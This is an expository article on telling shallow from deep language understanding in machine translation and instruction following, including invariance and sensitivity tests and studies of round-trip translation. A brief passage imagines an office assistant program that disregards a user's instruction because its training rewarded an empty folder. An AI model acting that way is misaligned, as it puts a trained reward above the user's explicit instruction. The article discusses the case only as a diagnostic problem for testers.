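# Shallow and deep understanding in machine translation and instruction following

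## What it means to understand a sentence shallowly or deeply

In machine translation, software turns text in one language into text in another, and in instruction following, it carries out requests made in ordinary language. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both, often well enough that an observer can learn little from a correct result about how the system produced it. The system may have responded to what the sentence means, or it may have learned which words usually go with which responses.

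Suppose a household robot was trained on many commands containing "open" and "window", nearly all of which ended with an open window. If it relies on wording alone, it will open the window when told "Don't open the window." The same robot responds correctly to "Open the window", so testing it only on that command would not reveal the problem. A robot that worked from meaning would leave the window shut in response to both "Don't open the window" and "Keep the window closed", even though the two commands share only the words "the" and "window".

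To translate "The box was in the pen" into French, a system has to choose between *plume*, a pen for writing, and *parc*, an enclosure where small children play. A system that works from wording could choose whichever word most often translates "pen" in its data, probably *plume*. A system that works from meaning would choose *parc*, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens. A system that works from wording can still get this right by luck. If the word "toy" appears nearby, and "toy" tends to occur near playpens in the training data, the system will produce *parc* for a reason unrelated to the size of boxes.

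### Form, literal meaning and intended meaning

The surface form of a text is its words, word order and sentence structure, without their meaning. Its literal meaning is the meaning the rules of the language give it. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants understood or done, which may go beyond the literal meaning. "It's stuffy in here" is literally a remark about the air, but a guest who says it while looking at the window is probably asking for the window to be opened.

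The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, draw nearly the same distinctions and formalize them. Let E be the set of expressions in a language, S the set of conventional meanings and I the set of communicative intents, which are what people use language to convey. The relation C ⊆ E × S pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in the language. Meaning in the full sense is a relation M ⊆ E × I, which pairs expressions with the intents they can serve, and to understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. A listener does this in two steps, first from e to the conventional meaning s, and then from s to i using what they know about the situation and the speaker. The listener may have to rely mostly on the second step. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants them to put a hand inside their coat flap, which they couldn't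 learn from a dictionary entry for "Napoleon".

Shallow processing produces a response from surface features that usually accompany the right answer. In deep processing, the response follows the sentence's meaning even when its surface form suggests a different response. Both definitions concern behaviour and leave open whether a machine has anything like human comprehension. Ordinary accuracy scores are of limited use in telling the two apart, because shallow and deep processing give the same output when surface form and meaning agree. A system may also process one kind of sentence deeply and another shallowly.

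The way developers build a language model gives some reason to expect shallow processing. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers collect a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, Θ, to raise Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), the sum of the log-probabilities of each actual next token uᵢ given the k tokens before it. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and after that on judgements about which of several responses is better. To respond to a prompt, the model computes probabilities for the next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete.

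This procedure does not distinguish surface form from meaning. Any feature of the earlier text that improves the prediction is useful to the model, even if it is linked to the right answer only in the training data and not in general. Such a link is called a spurious correlation. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 case in which the language model BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When other researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that the telltale words no longer favoured one answer, BERT's performance fell to chance.

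### Two tests and the four patterns they give

Surface form and meaning usually change together, so a tester has to vary them separately. An invariance test changes the wording, keeps the meaning, and checks that the response stays the same. A sensitivity test changes the meaning, keeps the wording as close as possible, and checks that the response changes to match. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025), a doctoral thesis, has an example of each kind of change. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" give the same advice but share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice.

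*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presented a testing method called CheckList, borrowed the same two ideas from software engineering and called them the "invariance test" and the "directional expectation test". These tests are practical because the tester can compare two responses without first working out the correct answer to either input.

Put together, the two tests give four possible patterns:

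| | Response changes to match a change of meaning | Response does not change with the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Response stays the same under rewording** | The system follows the meaning | The system ignores the text |
| **Response changes under rewording** | Mixed | The system follows surface cues |

A robot that opens the window whatever anyone says ignores the text. One that opens it for both "Open the window" and "Don't open the window", but not for "Let some air in", follows surface cues. The mixed cell is the least uniform of the four, because it holds both systems that usually follow the meaning but fail on unusual phrasing and systems that follow the meaning of some words and only the form of others. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes part of this as a gap between latent and reliable capability, where a model can contain the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve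 it under some phrasings of the question.

An invariance test alone cannot show whether a system follows the meaning of a text or ignores the text. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) studied DynoNet, a program that plays a cooperative game in which two bots, each with a private list, chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. Their usual edits to the messages did not hurt its performance, whether the edits kept the meaning or changed it. They then replaced the bots' messages with random words, in one version keeping only the names of the listed items. They concluded that DynoNet, which would have looked robust on an invariance test, paid attention only to those names in the messages.

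The same study contains a fair example of a system that follows surface cues. Niu and Bansal took a neural dialogue model trained on technical-support chats and scored how well the technical verbs and nouns in its replies matched those in the human replies. On unaltered messages, it scored 5.94 out of 100 for verbs and 3.52 for nouns. Automatically paraphrasing the messages lowered these scores to 4.25 and 2.48. Negating the main verb did not change them significantly (6.06 and 3.42), although a user who says the opposite should get a different reply. The scores were very low to begin with, automatic paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, and the model is far older than anything in use now. Still, a stronger reaction to rewording than to a reversal of meaning is the pattern to look for in a system that follows surface cues.

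The measures that testers use have the same limit. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines paraphrase consistency as the share of rewordings that produce the most common answer, so if eight of ten rewordings produce the same answer, the score is 0.8. The paper states that this score measures a model's agreement with itself, not correctness. A model that answers "yes" to everything scores 1. The paper also says testers should make the model choose the most probable token at every step, because the randomness in ordinary text generation can otherwise produce differences that look like an effect of the wording.

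Sensitivity tests have the opposite flaw, because a system that reacts to any edit at all can often pass them when there are only two possible responses. A robot with a crude rule for the word "not" will correctly distinguish "Open the window" from "Do not open the window". Its mistake shows only when the first command is reworded as "Do not leave the window shut". *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore scores invariance and sensitivity separately, for systems that rate how well a caption fits a picture. Its invariance error is the average shift in the rating when the caption is reworded. For sensitivity, it reports how far the rating drops when the caption becomes false, and how often the true caption gets a higher rating than the false one, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

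Even together, the two tests depend on the tester's judgement that the reworded version means the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured agreement among the grades that language models gave to other models' output. Chance-corrected agreement, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.89 with a fixed prompt to 0.24 when the grading instructions were paraphrased, although an automatic similarity score had rated the paraphrases as very close to each other. One explanation the paper offers is that the models respond to emphasis, tone and implication as well as content. If so, part of the instability may come from small but real differences in what the prompts convey. "Could you open the window?" and "Open the window. Now." request the same action, but a listener who treated them identically would miss the difference in tone. An invariance test therefore needs rewordings whose differences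 should not matter for the response being tested.

### Three ways of not following an instruction

Someone tells an office assistant program, "Archive last year's invoices, but leave the unpaid ones where they are." The unpaid invoices end up in the archive anyway. There are at least three possible explanations.

The program may have misread the instruction, meaning that it acted wrongly because it took the instruction to mean something else. For example, it may have taken "unpaid" to cover only invoices past their due date. Another possibility is an execution failure, in which the program read the instruction correctly but could not tell which invoices to leave because it had no access to the payment records. A third is disregard, in which the program read the instruction correctly and had the records but moved everything anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded an empty folder. The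 folder looks the same in each case, but only misreading bears directly on whether the program processed the sentence shallowly or deeply.

Cognitive scientists face a related problem when they separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person does on a given occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. Similarly, they write, a model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to different continuations. A single success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the underlying capacity.

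Rewording the instruction helps to distinguish the three explanations. If the program moves the right invoices when the user writes "Move only the paid invoices from last year", it evidently had the access it needed, and misreading is the most likely explanation for the first failure. If it fails under every phrasing, a lack of means or disregard becomes more likely, though it may still be misreading the instruction. The tester can also ask the system to restate the instruction, but this check is weaker than it looks for language models, because a correct restatement does not guarantee that the same reading guided the action. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme and then fail to apply it, in ways no human who could define it would. Disregard is the hardest of the three to establish, because the tester must first show that the system interpreted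 the instruction correctly and could have followed it.

### Can wording alone be enough?

Researchers were arguing about whether a machine needs meaning long before language models existed. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher and linguist Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen." In the context he gave, little John was looking for his toy box, found it, and was very happy. Every competent reader takes "pen" to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do the same.

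Bar-Hillel was arguing against a proposal by Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had helped launch the field. Weaver suggested that a machine could determine the sense of a word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, and that this knowledge is in neither the paragraph nor the dictionary. He offered a pair of sentences that would serve today as a sensitivity test: "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." Both contain the same words, so a method that ignores word order must translate "pen" the same way in each and will get one of them wrong.

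Colleagues objected that one could give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people do not store most of what they know but infer it when needed. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs can infer that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. Nobody in 1960 had a serious proposal for a machine that would make such inferences when a human would. Bar-Hillel granted that sentences requiring such knowledge might be rare in scientific texts, but as long as they occurred sometimes, output of human quality would require a human editor. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made a similar criticism of Google Translate.

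If Bar-Hillel is right, systems will fail any test in which the wording allows two readings and only knowledge of the world decides between them. His argument is weakest in assuming that people would have to write the encyclopedia by hand, since pretraining on trillions of words gives a model a good deal of knowledge about the world that nobody entered explicitly. His point that a system must also draw inferences from its knowledge still stands. A model may have learned that boxes are bigger than pens and still not use that fact to interpret a sentence.

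Bender and Koller's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a system with unlimited text. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, since meaning connects form to something outside language and the training data contain only the form. They illustrate this with two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and that she has some sticks and needs a weapon, the octopus has nothing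 useful to send, since it has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything outside the messages.

In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then requiring it to run a program. They consider this demand ridiculous because the training data never contained the information needed to meet it.

On Bender and Koller's view, a system trained on form should do well when test items resemble its training text and fail on requests that are new enough. They also discuss systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any paired translations. They write that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they answer that accurate translation may turn out not to require understanding. This answer is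 consistent, but it means that good translation counts neither for nor against their thesis, so commands about the physical world become the better test.

They also exclude from their claim models trained on pictures, records of interaction, or texts labelled for how they relate in meaning. These limits matter for today's models, which receive instruction training. Many also take in images, and some run code and observe the result. Van Duijn and colleagues think these changes weaken the premise of the octopus story. They note, though, that the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and that to their knowledge nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how a model represents meaning.

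Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller wrongly assume that reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world, gives the word its meaning. "Justice" refers to no particular object, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even a postage stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record, and people would still recognise it as a stamp, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. The concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its role. On a theory that bases meaning on such roles, a system with the right relations among its internal states has at least part of the meaning.

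Text can reveal these relations because people with the relevant concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare the task to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion, which carry information about gravity because gravity produced the motion. They do not claim that the relations can be fully recovered from text. They treat reference as one aspect of meaning, important for some words and not for others. They also list what text-trained models lack, including knowledge of the goals that drive people's choice of words, and expect more errors when a model has to reason about hypothetical situations.

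Their account predicts that a model should stay stable under rewording and respond to changes of meaning where text is rich in the relevant relations, and do worse where the meaning depends on appearance, physical action or a speaker's purpose. Bar-Hillel's example falls between these cases. The relative size of boxes and pens is a physical fact, but it is also a relation among concepts, and Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which word representations learned from text captured scales such as small to big.

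About half the language-technology researchers surveyed in 2022 agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. More recent work has not settled the disagreement, although Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, use invented languages to argue that surface statistics cannot explain everything models do. Van Duijn and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that text gives models a conceptual structure that mirrors aspects of the world, and that models use it in ways that remain sensitive to wording. They cite a study in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden sentence was likely and 13 per cent when it was unlikely, although the rule was the same. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their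 accuracy.

Invariance and sensitivity tests cannot settle all of these disagreements. A system that passed both kinds of test in every case would refute Bar-Hillel, whose claim was about what programs can produce. Bender and Koller could reply that the system had been trained on more than form. Piantadosi and Hill hold that we cannot tell which meanings a system has from its training data or architecture, and should look instead at the relations among its internal states.

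## Round-trip translation

People who cannot read the target language often check a machine translation by translating it back. For example, they ask the system to translate an English sentence into Italian (the forward translation), then give it only the Italian and ask for English (the back translation). They compare the result with the original sentence. Researchers do the same on a larger scale, sometimes passing the text through several languages before returning to the first. They usually use a program or another language model to make the comparison.

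A sentence may come back intact from a round trip through Italian even if the system did not understand it. The argument for using the round trip as a test of understanding is that English and Italian share few words, so a system should not be able to get a sentence through Italian by keeping its surface form. If the meaning comes back, the argument goes, the Italian must have carried it, and the system must have understood the English to translate it. On this view, round-trip translation is an invariance test in which the system does the rewording itself. However, the original sentence may come back even when the Italian was wrong, and a system can produce correct Italian through shallow processing.

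### Two translations, one result

A bad result does not show which of the two translations went wrong. In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) used Babelfish, a free online translator, to translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian and back. It came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Somers considers the Italian, "Selezioni questo collegamento per guardare il nostro Home Page", quite acceptable apart from a possible gender error, so anyone who judged the system by the final English would have rejected a usable translation.

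A round trip can reproduce the original text even when the first translation is bad. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", which means nothing to a Portuguese reader, and then translated that back into a perfect "tit for tat". A *melharuco* is a bird, so the system had apparently taken "tit" in the wrong sense, but translating the word back reversed the mistake. "Tat" survived because the system never translated it. A system that copied every word unchanged would likewise get a perfect score on any round trip.

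Newer systems can hide errors in another way, because language models tend to produce probable, fluent text and the back translation may correct mistakes made in the forward translation. Suppose a foreign version of "Take one tablet every four hours" has lost the word for "every". A model trained on thousands of such instructions may well restore it, so the English reader would see a correct sentence even though the patient's version is wrong. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of multilingual manuals for farm machinery, cites research in which the second system recovered the content of the original and made a wrong translation look correct.

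Many testers use one model for both directions. The benchmark *M-GATE* (2026) does this and describes its result as a measure of the model's combined behaviour. It sends each request separately, so the model cannot look up the original sentence. When translating back, however, the model can still undo a peculiar choice it made in the first translation.

Somers tested whether these weaknesses average out over longer texts. He took four texts of about 100 sentences each, two from French tourist offices and two from the European Parliament, and ran them through five free online translators and back. He scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. He compared the forward translations with human translations and the back translations with the original texts. Over the 20 pairs, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.04, where 1 is perfect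 agreement and 0 is none. A second word-matching measure gave 0.61, which Somers considered far from useful for choosing a system. For two of the four texts, the best forward translator came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

In a second experiment, Somers asked whether people could use a round trip to predict how well their own text would translate. He compared three easy texts (*Goldilocks*, Canadian weather forecasts and tourist phrases) with three of the harder ones. The easy texts got better forward translations, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six.

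His explanation in effect describes shallow processing. When the systems could not analyse a sentence, they translated it word by word, which tends to return most of the original words on the way back. One sentence about an acquittal came back beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and still scored 0.59, because it contained about two thirds of the original words. Round-trip scores were often higher than forward scores, especially when the forward translation was poor.

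Somers added that his conclusion depended on measures that reward matching words, and that he would have liked to repeat the work with human raters. In 2006, van Zaanen and Zwarts followed up with *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, which combined several translation engines to reduce the effect of any one engine's errors and again found the method unusable. Later research partly supports Somers's doubt about the measures. According to *INVAR-Agri*, when researchers compared meanings instead of words, round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences, which makes them a weak check on whether one particular instruction came through.

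*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested round-trip translation on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, ranking them by how much of the original wording was lost when they were translated back. The worst fifth contained 67.1 per cent of the serious errors, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. But a single poor result did not reliably indicate a serious error, since fewer than one in four translations in that fifth had one. The sample was also deliberately rich in difficult passages, which makes errors easier to rank. A rival score, based mainly on how unusual the source passage was and using no back translation, caught 147 serious errors, compared with 139 for the round trip, and 128 of these were the same. Much of what the round trip detected may therefore have been the difficulty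 of a passage rather than errors in a particular translation of it.

Evidence on whether the method helps users is also mixed. *INVAR-Agri* cites a study in which back translation raised the confidence of 52 users but not the quality of their translations. In another study, with physicians, back translation exposed a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality estimate did. The results are compatible because noticing a dangerous translation is a different task from producing a better one.

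### The Lost in Translation benchmark

Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that the classical objections are much weaker for modern language models. They began by criticising existing multilingual tests, many of which pose mathematics or general-knowledge questions in several languages. They found that scores on these tests mainly reflect mathematical ability and factual recall. A round trip needs no human reference translation, and its judge only compares two English texts, so the judge need not be better at Quechua than the model under test.

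Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, consists of 200 English texts. A fifth are academic abstracts, a fifth are informal writing with slang and idioms, and the rest test particular aspects of meaning, such as logical entailment, implication, politeness and the speaker's purpose. Each text goes through eight separate chains of four languages before returning to English, which makes 1,600 samples. The East Asian chain, for example, goes from Japanese to Korean to Chinese to Russian.

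Skorobogat and colleagues class three chains as high-resource (a lot of training text exists in those languages), three as medium-resource and two as low-resource. The low-resource chains are Swahili → Arabic → Hausa → Amharic and Portuguese → Quechua → Spanish → Guarani, so each includes at least one language with plenty of text. At every step, the researchers prompt the model for a natural, idiomatic translation that preserves meaning and tone without adding or omitting anything.

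The language model Grok 4.1 Fast then compares the final English with the original and lists the errors. A minor error, such as awkward phrasing, subtracts 1 point. A major error, which alters the meaning, subtracts 5, and a critical error, such as invented content or a complete loss of meaning, subtracts 25. A text passes if it scores at least 80. If the count starts from 100, as is usual in this kind of scoring, one critical error fails a text, but a text with four major errors and no others still passes. A text that passes is therefore broadly usable, but some of its meaning may have changed.

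The benchmark's developers tested 22 models and model variants. For five of them, the table gives the percentage of texts that passed. "Thinking" variants reason step by step before answering, and "instruct" variants do not.

| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B (instruct) | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
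| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking) | 89.5 | 82.0 | 28.0 |
| GLM-5 (thinking) | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-30B (instruct) | 42.3 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

The low-resource averages combine two chains with very different pass rates. Gemini-3-Flash passed 78.5 per cent on the African chain and 40.0 per cent on the South American one. Gemma-4-31B, the runner-up, passed 60.0 and 4.0 per cent. Most of the 22 models were openly released, and none was a flagship model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

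Informal text had the lowest average pass rate across all models and chains, at 30.8 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for texts that test plain truth conditions and entailment. Skorobogat and colleagues also wrote 60 sentences to target the known weak points of round-trip translation. Of these, idioms and cultural metaphors had the lowest pass rate, at 35.3 per cent, and physical words used for abstract things, as in "a heavy decision", had the highest, at 54.8 per cent.

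They report that step-by-step reasoning consistently lowers performance on informal text, but their figures are mixed. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's pass rate on informal text fell from 36.6 to 27.8 per cent, while GLM-5's rose from 33.1 to 45.9.

A model that copied the English would have passed on every chain, so the collapse on the low-resource chains is good evidence that the models were not copying. Skorobogat and colleagues also examined examples by hand and found that stronger models often preserved an awkward intermediate translation instead of repairing it. They attribute this to the instruction to translate faithfully and conclude that errors survive to the end, where the judge can detect them. This conclusion does not account for "tit for tat", which came back perfect because the system translated it literally in both directions. The more faithfully a model translates a literal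 rendering of an idiom, the more likely the original idiom is to reappear. The judge cannot detect the literal rendering, because it is given only the first and last texts.

Skorobogat and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 between round-trip scores and user ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote on the answers of competing models. They calculated it from six model variants (three models, each with and without reasoning). With six items and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings agree except for one swap between neighbours. The agreement is close, but there is very little data, and Skorobogat and colleagues present such correlations as an indication of direction, not as standalone tests. The scores came from round trips through one language at a time, using seven widely used languages such as French and Chinese. The correlation does not validate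 the results for Hausa or Guarani, because the scores from the eight chains were not included.

The correlation is especially important because Skorobogat and colleagues use it, rather than human ratings of the translations, to validate their judge. They describe their results as robust to the choice of judge, but the comparison they report varies the scoring rule and keeps Grok as the judge. The rule makes some difference. When Grok gave an overall mark from 0 to 100, Gemini-3-Flash averaged 79.4 on the low-resource chains and the runner-up, now Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 64.4, a smaller gap than the one between 59.2 and 32.0. The wording of the judge's prompt may also matter, given how far agreement among model graders fell in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* when researchers paraphrased the grading instructions.

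### What five steps do to a small loss

A chain of four languages takes five translations, counting the return to English, so the pass rates understate how well a model does on any one of them. Suppose that each translation either keeps the meaning of a text or destroys it, that the chance p of keeping it is the same each time, and that it does not depend on what happened before. A text then survives the whole chain with probability p⁵, and p is the fifth root of the pass rate:

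- 97.0 per cent overall gives 0.970^(1/5) ≈ 0.994, or about 99.4 per cent per translation.
- 59.2 per cent overall gives 0.592^(1/5) ≈ 0.900, or about 90 per cent per translation.
- 32.0 per cent overall gives 0.320^(1/5) ≈ 0.796, or about 80 per cent per translation.

On these assumptions, losing one text in ten at each step means losing four in ten by the end. A single translation into Swahili should do better than the 59.2 per cent suggests.

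None of the assumptions holds, so the per-step figures are only an illustration. Loss of meaning is a matter of degree, and a text can fail because of several errors that would not have failed it individually. The steps also differ in difficulty. Gemini-3-Flash presumably loses almost no meaning between English and Portuguese, so the failures on the South American chain probably come from the four steps into and out of Quechua and Guarani. Spreading the 40.0 per cent pass rate over those four steps gives about 80 per cent per step instead of 83.

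The losses are also not independent. A text full of slang is likely to cause problems at every step, while a plain text may cause none. A detail lost at one step also cannot be lost again at a later one.

### When the words survive and the meaning does not

*Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation* (Kopanov and Atanasova, 2026) reaches a much gloomier conclusion about what round trips do to meaning. Kopanov and Atanasova studied round trips as a way to produce paraphrases, which researchers use to enlarge training data. They translated 200 English passages of 200 to 250 words, all written by language models, through ten successive round trips via Bulgarian, Russian or Chinese, or via two of these. The translators were googletrans, an unofficial tool for using Google Translate, and three small language models: GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku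 4.5 and GPT-5-nano.

Their main measure of meaning was xCOMET, a neural network that other researchers had trained on human judgements of translation quality. It compares a text with a reference and marks where they diverge. After ten round trips, the best combination of translator, route and source text reached 0.646, below Kopanov and Atanasova's own threshold of 0.70 for "good". Averaged over six routes, GPT-4o mini scored 0.526 and googletrans 0.222. The text nevertheless remained fluent, and GPT-4o mini's output scored "excellent" throughout on a separate quality measure.

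Word overlap was a poor guide to these losses. For one set of passages, after ten trips through Bulgarian, googletrans kept more of the original wording than GPT-5-nano (BLEU 0.454 against 0.431) but scored far lower on xCOMET (0.331 against 0.559). Kopanov and Atanasova call this a "surface fidelity trap", and it is the pattern Somers described, now in a modern system. The reversal disappeared on the longer route through Bulgarian and Russian. After a single trip through Bulgarian, a simple count of shared word pairs also ranked the four translators in the same order as xCOMET.

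The googletrans results also show that a text surviving a round trip does not imply that the system understood it. After about five trips, the output stopped changing because the system had reached a text that it translated into Bulgarian and back without altering a word. That text would then have passed any round-trip test, even though xCOMET rated it far from the original.

The loss of meaning is harder to measure, because xCOMET makes mistakes in both directions. It treats departures from the reference as possible errors, so it penalises fair paraphrase. One news passage scored 0.014 after a single trip, although almost nothing had changed beyond substitutions such as "The results show" for "The findings indicate". Most of the penalty came from formatting symbols. But a legal clause scored 0.817 after ten trips, although GPT-4o mini had replaced "affiliates" with "subsidiaries", a narrower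 term that could protect fewer parties from liability.

Kopanov and Atanasova then inspected 54 pairs of original and final texts by hand. Of thirteen legal texts that scored above 0.72, ten contained substitutions with legal consequences, including "violence" for "harassment". Among the low-scoring texts, three versions of the same news passage had nearly identical scores. One matched the original almost word for word, one had changed "underestimate" to "overestimate", and in the third, googletrans had turned a system that regulates the global climate into a "global air-conditioning system".

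Kopanov and Atanasova argue that their comparisons between translators still hold because averaged xCOMET scores ranked the four in the same order as their own reading did. That seems right, but a correct ranking does not make the absolute scores meaningful. If a nearly unchanged passage can score 0.012, an average of 0.526 cannot show that GPT-4o mini lost half the meaning or that its results were "poor". The examples they found by hand better support their case against using round trips for legal or medical text.

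### Where the two studies disagree

The two studies mostly measured different things, so a pass rate of 97.0 per cent in the first and a best score of 0.646 in the second do not necessarily contradict each other. Skorobogat and colleagues counted texts above a pass mark, while Kopanov and Atanasova averaged a score that falls with every departure from the original wording. A passage in which "affiliates" has become "subsidiaries" would probably pass in the first study, since a single major error lowers the score by only 5 points. A nearly verbatim news passage with unusual formatting would also pass in the first study but score close to zero in the second. The studies also used different models and texts.

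The number of trips had a limited effect on scores. On the Bulgarian route, for one set of passages, GPT-4o mini scored 0.639 after the first trip and 0.640 after the tenth. If the score measured the share of meaning preserved, and each trip independently kept 63.9 per cent of what was left, only about 1 per cent would have remained after ten trips. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-nano fell from trip to trip, but by no more than about a fifth over the whole series.

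Studies disagree about whether models repair awkward sentences during round-trip translation. Skorobogat and colleagues found strong models passing them along unchanged. Kopanov and Atanasova measured fluency after every trip and found that it often recovered. GPT-5-nano's fluency score rose noticeably on 28 to 38 per cent of the trips after the first. They attribute this to the model's tendency to produce fluent text, which would also lead a back translation to cover up an error. Both findings could be true of different models and prompts, since Skorobogat and colleagues were describing the stronger models and had told them to preserve tone. But the first finding rests on reading examples and the second on an automatic score, and neither study had independent human raters check the intermediate texts.

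They also differ on what round trips are good for. Skorobogat and colleagues recommend them for ranking models, while Kopanov and Atanasova advise against relying on them to preserve the meaning of a particular document. These recommendations can be reconciled, because a ranking can still be accurate when many individual texts are misjudged, as long as the errors do not favour one model, whereas the reader of a contract depends on a single text.

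### Survival and understanding

When a paragraph passes through Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian and returns as good English with its meaning largely intact, some shallow explanations become implausible. English shares too few words with those languages for the system to have relied on them. Word-by-word substitution would have scrambled the sentences, and a judge that reads for sense would have noticed, even if the BLEU score didn't reflect it. Whatever the model does internally, it must have kept most of the distinctions that matter to the meaning, across languages that express them in different ways.

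A translation that survives the round trip may still be wrong wherever the English was ambiguous. Suppose a system translates Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen" into French with the word for a writing pen instead of a playpen. Translating back turns that word into "pen" and restores the original sentence perfectly. A longer chain of languages might not expose the mistake either, because each language has a word for a writing pen, and the last step can turn that word back into "pen". A round trip that starts from the ambiguous language is therefore poorly suited to detecting this kind of mistake.

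A failed round trip is also weak evidence of shallow processing. All eight chains in Lost in Translation start from the same 200 English texts. Gemini-3-Flash is very unlikely to have understood them on the way to Japanese but misunderstood them on the way to Swahili, so most of its drop from 97.0 to 59.2 per cent must come from how well it reads and writes the other languages. That is a failure of execution rather than a misreading of the English. The model may also misread a Quechua sentence later in the chain, but it wrote that sentence itself, perhaps badly.

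A tester could add a sensitivity test by sending both "Open the window" and "Do not open the window" through the round trip and checking that the results still differ in the same way. A system that copied its input would also pass this test. Someone has to read the French to find out which sense of "pen" the system chose.

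## Translating sentences whose wording does not settle their meaning

Translators constantly face choices like the one over Bar-Hillel's "pen", because languages differ in what a speaker must make explicit. French has an informal *tu* and a formal *vous* where English has only "you", so the translator needs to know the relationship between the two people. "I never eat meat, but my brother does" cannot end on a bare auxiliary in French, so the translator has to supply a verb (*mais mon frère en mange*).

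Pronouns cause the same difficulty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who hasn't been to the river for a while and then says, "It feels great to finally see it." The last "it" is the river. The French pronoun here has to agree in gender with the noun it stands for. If the translator has called the river a *rivière*, which is feminine, the sentence must be "C'est chouette de *la* voir enfin." If the translator has called it a *fleuve*, a masculine word for a river that reaches the sea, *la* becomes *le*. The translator therefore has to work out from the previous sentence what "it" refers to, and check which French noun was used for it.

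That example has only one plausible noun. In "The vase did not fit in the box because it was too big", "it" could grammatically refer to either object. Only the vase's being too big would explain why it didn't fit, and *vase* is masculine in French, so the translator must write *il était trop grand*. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the box, and *boîte* (box) is feminine, so the translation becomes *elle était trop petite*. The pair is a good sensitivity test because changing the adjective should also change the French pronoun. Grammar is enough to translate the river example, but getting both of these sentences right for the right reason requires some knowledge of containers.

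### Hofstadter's test of Google Translate

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*, Hofstadter described a household that owns two of everything, including "his car and her car", two sets of towels and two libraries. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "his car" and "her car" are both *sa voiture*. Google Translate, which had recently switched to neural networks, produced "sa voiture et sa voiture". Each half is correct on its own, but together they lose the point of the sentence, that one car is his and the other hers.

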